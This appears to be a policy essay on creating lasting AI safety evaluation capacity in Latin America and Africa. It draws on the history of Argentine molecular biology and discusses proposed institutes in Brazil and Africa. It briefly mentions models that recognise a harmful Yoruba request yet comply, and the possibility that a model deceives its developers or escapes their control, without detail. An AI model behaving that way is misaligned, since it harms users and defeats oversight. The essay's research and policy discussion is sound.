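Local testing is probably the best first project for a new safety group in Latin America or Africa, but it should choose projects that also answer a general question. For example, it could study why a model recognises that a request in Yoruba is harmful and still complies. This research requires Yoruba speakers, but its results could help explain why models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests in English.

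## Permanent posts and public institutes

Researchers have to keep writing new safety tests as companies train their models on the old ones. Student volunteers graduate and grants run out, often within a year or two, so a ten-year research programme needs at least a few people who expect to stay in their jobs that long.

### What a permanent post adds

The sociologist Pablo Kreimer helped build a research field in Argentina. When he began studying science policy in the mid-1980s, the University of Buenos Aires had no course on the sociology of science. He went to Paris, returned in 1994 and joined the National University of Quilmes, near Buenos Aires. In the interview *No solamente hay comunidades científicas periféricas, también hay objetos de investigación periféricos* (Herrera García and Kreimer, 2022), he recalls deciding that a field needs training, somewhere to publish and occasions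 to meet, so he and his colleagues started a master's degree, a journal and a regional conference. He taught the introductory course for 25 years, and he names ten people who wrote theses in his group.

Kreimer's list leaves out a salary, perhaps because by then he had one. A doctorate takes about five years, so a researcher on a two-year grant cannot promise to see a student through it. A professor who supervises three doctoral students at a time for 30 years can train:

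3 × 30 ÷ 5 = 18 people.

A donor can make a post permanent by investing enough money to pay the salary from the returns. At the $36,000 a year that BAISH budgets for a senior post, and with a return of 4% after inflation, this would take:

$36,000 ÷ 0.04 = $900,000.

The two known grants to Condor Camp came to slightly more than that. The same money could have paid one senior researcher in Latin America indefinitely, although not the researcher's students or computing. Few donors would risk so much on one person. A university or science council can create the same post without raising the money first, so such posts are more likely to come from public institutions.

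Permanent posts also have drawbacks. If people hold them for 30 years, a field with 30 posts has about one vacancy a year, and most of the students it trains will have to work elsewhere. Someone hired in 2026 for skill with one kind of test may still hold the post long after that test is useless.

### Molecular biology at the Malbrán Institute

Argentina once created full-time posts in molecular biology, then a new field, at a state institute and lost nearly all of them within five years. The Malbrán Institute in Buenos Aires opened Latin America's first molecular biology laboratories in 1957, four years after James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA.

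The institute's staff had mostly worked part-time, making vaccines and serums and monitoring epidemics. A new director, Ignacio Pirosky, wanted it to resemble the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where he had worked in the 1940s. *Contra viento y marea* (Kreimer, García and colleagues, 2016), a history of several Argentine research fields, reports that he hired 90 people through an open competition. He also set up fellowships for study abroad and bought about $150,000 of equipment. A biologist from the Pasteur Institute came to help plan the research. César Milstein, a young Argentine chemist who had worked at Cambridge, led the division of molecular biology.

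This was more than any AI safety group in Latin America has today. But in 1962, the year the armed forces overthrew President Arturo Frondizi, the health minister took control of the institute, removed Pirosky and reversed most of his changes. Most of the researchers from the competition resigned or lost their jobs.

The coup was only part of the reason. Pirosky had created full-time posts inside a ministry that did not want the research. The older staff and the health authorities thought the institute's job was to control epidemics, and hardly anyone except the new researchers supported the new programme.

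Milstein resigned in solidarity and asked Luis Leloir, the country's leading biochemist, for a place at the Fundación Campomar, a private research institute. Leloir told him there was no room. Kreimer and colleagues think Leloir saw molecular biology as a set of auxiliary techniques for biochemists rather than a new field. But they rely on an interview Milstein gave 37 years later, and the institute may have been full. Milstein went back to Cambridge, where his research on antibodies won him a share of the 1984 Nobel Prize in medicine. At the Malbrán, the new instruments sat unused until they were obsolete and the institute scrapped them.

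### The 1966 assault and the recovery

Universities were not safe either. On 29 July 1966, a month after another coup, police stormed faculties of the University of Buenos Aires and used batons to beat students and staff who were protesting against the new government's decision to end the university's autonomy. Hundreds of academics resigned, and about 300 emigrated. The university's computing institute, which ran the country's first scientific computer, lost most of its staff.

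The violence was worst at the faculty of exact and natural sciences. Kreimer and colleagues mention only two attempts to start a new molecular biology group after the Malbrán's collapse, and one of them was there.

The recovery began in the early 1970s at Leloir's institute. Israel Algranati proposed research outside its usual subjects, and this time Leloir agreed, over the objections of some colleagues. Other scientists returned from abroad with new methods. Héctor Torres had not trained abroad when he formed his group, but in 1975 five of its seven members were studying in foreign laboratories. In 1981 CONICET, the national science council, recognised his project as the country's first programme in genetic engineering and molecular biology. Two years later the project became a separate institute.

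CONICET had also introduced a system of research careers in the early 1960s. A scientist who wins a place becomes a public employee, but can work at a university, at one of the council's own institutes or at a private one such as Leloir's. The salary therefore does not depend on a single laboratory, and a researcher whose laboratory closes can look for another without leaving science. The system does not protect researchers from a government that makes cuts across the whole council, as Javier Milei's has done. It also did not protect everyone under the military regime of 1976 to 1983, which forced another molecular biology group out of the University of La Plata. That group returned after democracy was restored, and laboratories then multiplied across the country.

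The equipment and the Malbrán's research division were lost in the 1960s, and what remained was mainly people's skills, their contacts abroad, and one respected institute that a minister could not easily take over. Molecular biology was spreading through the life sciences everywhere, so it would probably have reached Argentina again anyway, but the country lost Milstein and about ten years.

Stability also had a drawback at Leloir's institute. The security that helped it survive both crises also let it turn away Milstein, a future Nobel laureate, because his subject did not seem important. He might have stayed if Buenos Aires had had another institute where he could apply.

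A young AI safety researcher could use the same career system today. CONICET already funds a doctoral student working on safer AI models, and an AISAR graduate could take the same route and later apply for a career post in computer science.

### Government institutes in late 2026

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, counted eight such institutes by February 2025. They are government bodies that focus on the technical study of advanced AI, and they can advise but not regulate. In November 2024 several governments formed an international network of institutes to share methods. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

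The June 2026 survey of Latin America found no working institute in the region and no Latin American country in the network, even as an observer. Neither seems to have changed since. Kenya still seems to be the network's only member from the Global South, loosely the poorer countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. This count excludes Singapore, which belongs to the United Nations' main group of developing countries but is very rich.

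Kenya joined without an institute, and its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, has represented it. Brazil or Chile could presumably ask for the same arrangement, which would require little more than the time of a few officials and advisers. But without a technical team at home, the envoy has few results to share and nobody to carry out joint tests.

In January 2025, India announced an institute that is supposed to divide its research among universities and other partners. This arrangement suits a country whose experts already work in many places, but makes it hard to tell how many people the institute has added. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's national AI programme, said in February 2026 that some institutions had expertise, but only a limited amount, and named the centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university.

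Brazil announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that it would create an institute focused on environmental uses of AI, but the institute does not seem to have opened. Meanwhile the government has found much more money for computing. Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* reports a package of 2.2 billion reais, or about €376 million, which includes a supercomputer and a national cloud service. One per cent of that package would pay the salaries of the ten-group evaluation pilot for at least ten years.

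Brazil's closest equivalent to a public institute is an AI centre at Inmetro, the state body for measurement and product standards. The centre aims to help Brazilians use products containing AI safely, but Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center* also describes the centre's work as "driven by industry demand". That is normal for a standards body, since manufacturers need to know how to pass its tests. But an evaluator of AI models would be weaker if the companies that make or sell the models could influence what it examined.

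### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

In 2025, ITS Rio, a research institute on technology and society, worked with CEBRI to design an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. It would study AI risks, adapt foreign tests and good practice to Brazil, and connect Brazilian researchers with one another and with institutes abroad. It would advise government and industry but not regulate them. Inmetro would continue its work on standards, and the data protection agency its work on personal data.

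The proposed institute would differ from existing ones mainly in who controls it. CEBRI's report recommends that neither the government nor companies run it alone, partly to prevent one group from capturing it. The Malbrán's history supports this, because a minister could not have reversed Pirosky's reforms so easily if other organisations had shared control. But shared control may also make it harder to get money and access to AI models. An AI company that lets a government test an unreleased model knows that officials must keep secrets and that the government has power over it. A board of professors, companies and charities may not have the same duty of secrecy or the same power.

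The word "opportunities" creates another difficulty. The authors think the debate has exaggerated existential threats from AI, and they want the institute to both promote useful applications and study risks. A ministry of finance may well be more willing to pay for an institute that does both, but the institute's staff might hesitate to publish bad results about a product they had encouraged hospitals to buy. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. The conflict would be milder in an institute that only gives advice.

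Microsoft paid for part of the report, and a large AI company has an obvious interest in an institute that cannot regulate it, though this does not make the design wrong. The proposal has no legal mandate or budget, so the institute's form in practice depends on who eventually funds it.

### Africa's proposals and its first hub

African researchers have put forward two main designs. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single institute for the continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study the region's risks, advise governments, and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models too.

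Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, suggest starting smaller, with a temporary group of experts. The Africa AI Council, which grew out of an alliance of 40 African countries, would bring the group together immediately. A permanent regional task force would follow, and could build on existing groups such as the ILINA Program. It would gradually become a place to exchange results as countries set up their own units.

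The smaller design seems more practical. National AI policies can take two years to put in place, and few African governments have started on safety. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries in an international index showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya showed a combination of government policies, government action and work by other organisations. A regional team could therefore serve many countries that have nobody working on AI safety.

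The task force's weakness is that it would sit inside a council that Wiaterek and colleagues expect to concentrate on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation. Its safety experts could end up like Milstein's group at the Malbrán, doing work that their parent organisation did not much want. Wiaterek and colleagues ask for the experts to have some independence, but formal independence would not help much if the council controlled their salaries. Neither proposal includes a budget or staff numbers.

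The University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The university runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, a non-profit. According to IDRC, Canada's agency for development research, the hub is the twelfth laboratory in the AI4D network at African public universities and the first to focus on policy and governance. IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry support the hub (AI4D, 2025, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*).

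The hub plans training and academic programmes as well as research. One of its early projects works with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls, and a university near those communities is better placed to do this than a laboratory in London. The hub's grant lasts several years, which is a real improvement on six-month contracts, but it does not provide permanent posts, and both funders are foreign governments. Britain said in 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The hub would be much more secure if the university took over even two or three of its salaries.

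### The network launched in New Delhi

Many countries will not have their own institute for years. That was one reason for the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began on 20 February 2026 at an international AI summit in New Delhi. Five organisations founded it: Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, the centre at IIT Madras and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 15 members from Africa, India and Latin America, including Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, and Masakhane, which works on African languages.

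Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, set out five projects for the first year in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of the launch:

- tests of AI models in many languages
- a classification of harms to women, for a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
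- an assessment of AI tools that give health information

The projects are mostly about systems already in use. None is about whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control. This is a sensible choice for organisations close to users and far from AI companies' laboratories, but a government worried about catastrophic risk will need other advisers.

The network does not seem to have published a budget or staff numbers, so its members presumably do most of the work with their own people and grants. They can share methods and speak together at international meetings, where a single group from Rio might get little attention. They cannot offer a researcher a career unless one of them raises the money for a post.

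There may also be too many networks. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, pointed out that others were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate. An organisation with 13 staff, like the Global Center on AI Governance, can spend much of its time at meetings run by other groups. Its annual report records more than 70 speaking engagements in a year.

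### University, non-profit or government

Within a few years, Argentina's molecular biologists tried to establish their field in a government institute, a university and a private institute. The government institute collapsed in 1962, police attacked the university in 1966, and the private institute, Leloir's, survived. But private institutes can be vulnerable too. Leloir's had nearly closed in the late 1950s after the businessman who funded it died, and an NIH grant helped to save it.

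The table compares the three for AI evaluation in a typical middle-income country. Individual institutions will differ.

| | University group | Independent non-profit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Modest, but posts can be permanent | Flexible, but contracts usually follow grants | Civil service rates, unless the state makes an exception |
| Independence | Staff mostly choose their topics, if they can fund them | Free of ministers, dependent on donors | Ministers set the mandate |
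| Access to models | Public and open-weight models | Deeper access for a few trusted groups | Best chance of testing before release |
| Political exposure | Budget cuts and attacks on autonomy | Loss of a donor, including a foreign government | A new minister can redirect or close it |

Governments can solve the pay problem if they want to. Britain's institute has offered senior technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, around half as a special allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. Few middle-income countries could pay that much, but they could add a smaller allowance in the same way. A machine learning specialist in São Paulo might accept much less than a company pays in exchange for a secure job and interesting work.

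Changes of government are harder to guard against. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Both bodies survived, but a researcher whose subject no longer fits an institute's priorities may have to change subject or leave. Richer countries have many other employers for such researchers. If a single institute were their only employer in Brazil, a change of minister could scatter most of the country's experts, as it did in Buenos Aires in 1962.

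Non-profits don't answer to ministers, but they often depend on a few donors. IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry fund all three of the Global Center on AI Governance's major projects. The center has also worked with Google and Meta, whose products an evaluator may need to criticise. Neither fact shows that anyone has influenced its findings, but a non-profit can lose its independence to donors or corporate partners.

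A mixture of permanent posts and a public institute is probably best where a national science council already exists. The council could pay permanent salaries to researchers in two or three universities or non-profits, and a small government unit could negotiate access to unreleased models and call on those researchers to test them. If a minister closed the unit, the country would lose access to the models but still have the researchers. Argentina's career system works roughly like this in other sciences, and India's plan for its institute would also spread the research across institutions. Somebody would need to check that academics can keep a company's secrets, which universities are not used to doing.

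### Could a small country rely on foreign evaluators?

One objection is that a country like Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, does not need permanent AI safety posts or a public institute of its own. The same models are used everywhere, and Britain's institute has better access to them, has far more money than Uruguay could provide, and publishes many of its results. Small countries already rely on foreign experts for difficult judgements. They commonly accept American or European certification of aircraft, for example, because repeating the work would be very expensive and add little.

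If a model helps users make a biological weapon, it will do so in Montevideo as well as in London, and one careful test is enough to detect the problem. This is a good argument against building a small copy of the British institute in every capital.

That is a weaker argument against having any experts at all. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China, Indonesia and Singapore grounded the aircraft before the American regulator that had certified it. They had people who could judge the evidence and act without repeating the certification. A government with no AI specialists could not easily tell whether a foreign evaluation was out of date, or whether it applied to the version of a model that its hospitals use.

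Foreign institutes will also tend to test what worries their own governments. Britain has little reason to examine how a chatbot answers a medical question in Guaraní. At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues add that countries outside the international discussions will miss some information about risks because nobody will volunteer it.

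Both sides could accept a division of labour. Foreign institutes would do the expensive tests of dangerous abilities, and a small national team would check whether the results applied in its own country, test local uses and report failures. Five people at BAISH's senior salary would cost $180,000 a year before computing and overheads. Countries that could not afford such a team could share one, much as Wiaterek and colleagues propose for Africa.

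A small country still could not force an American or Chinese company to fix its model, but it could refuse to buy the model. Aneja described public purchasing as an important way for poorer countries to influence the market. A ministry that buys a chatbot for every public clinic can reasonably require the supplier to pass a local test first, though it would need an employee who knew how to write the test.
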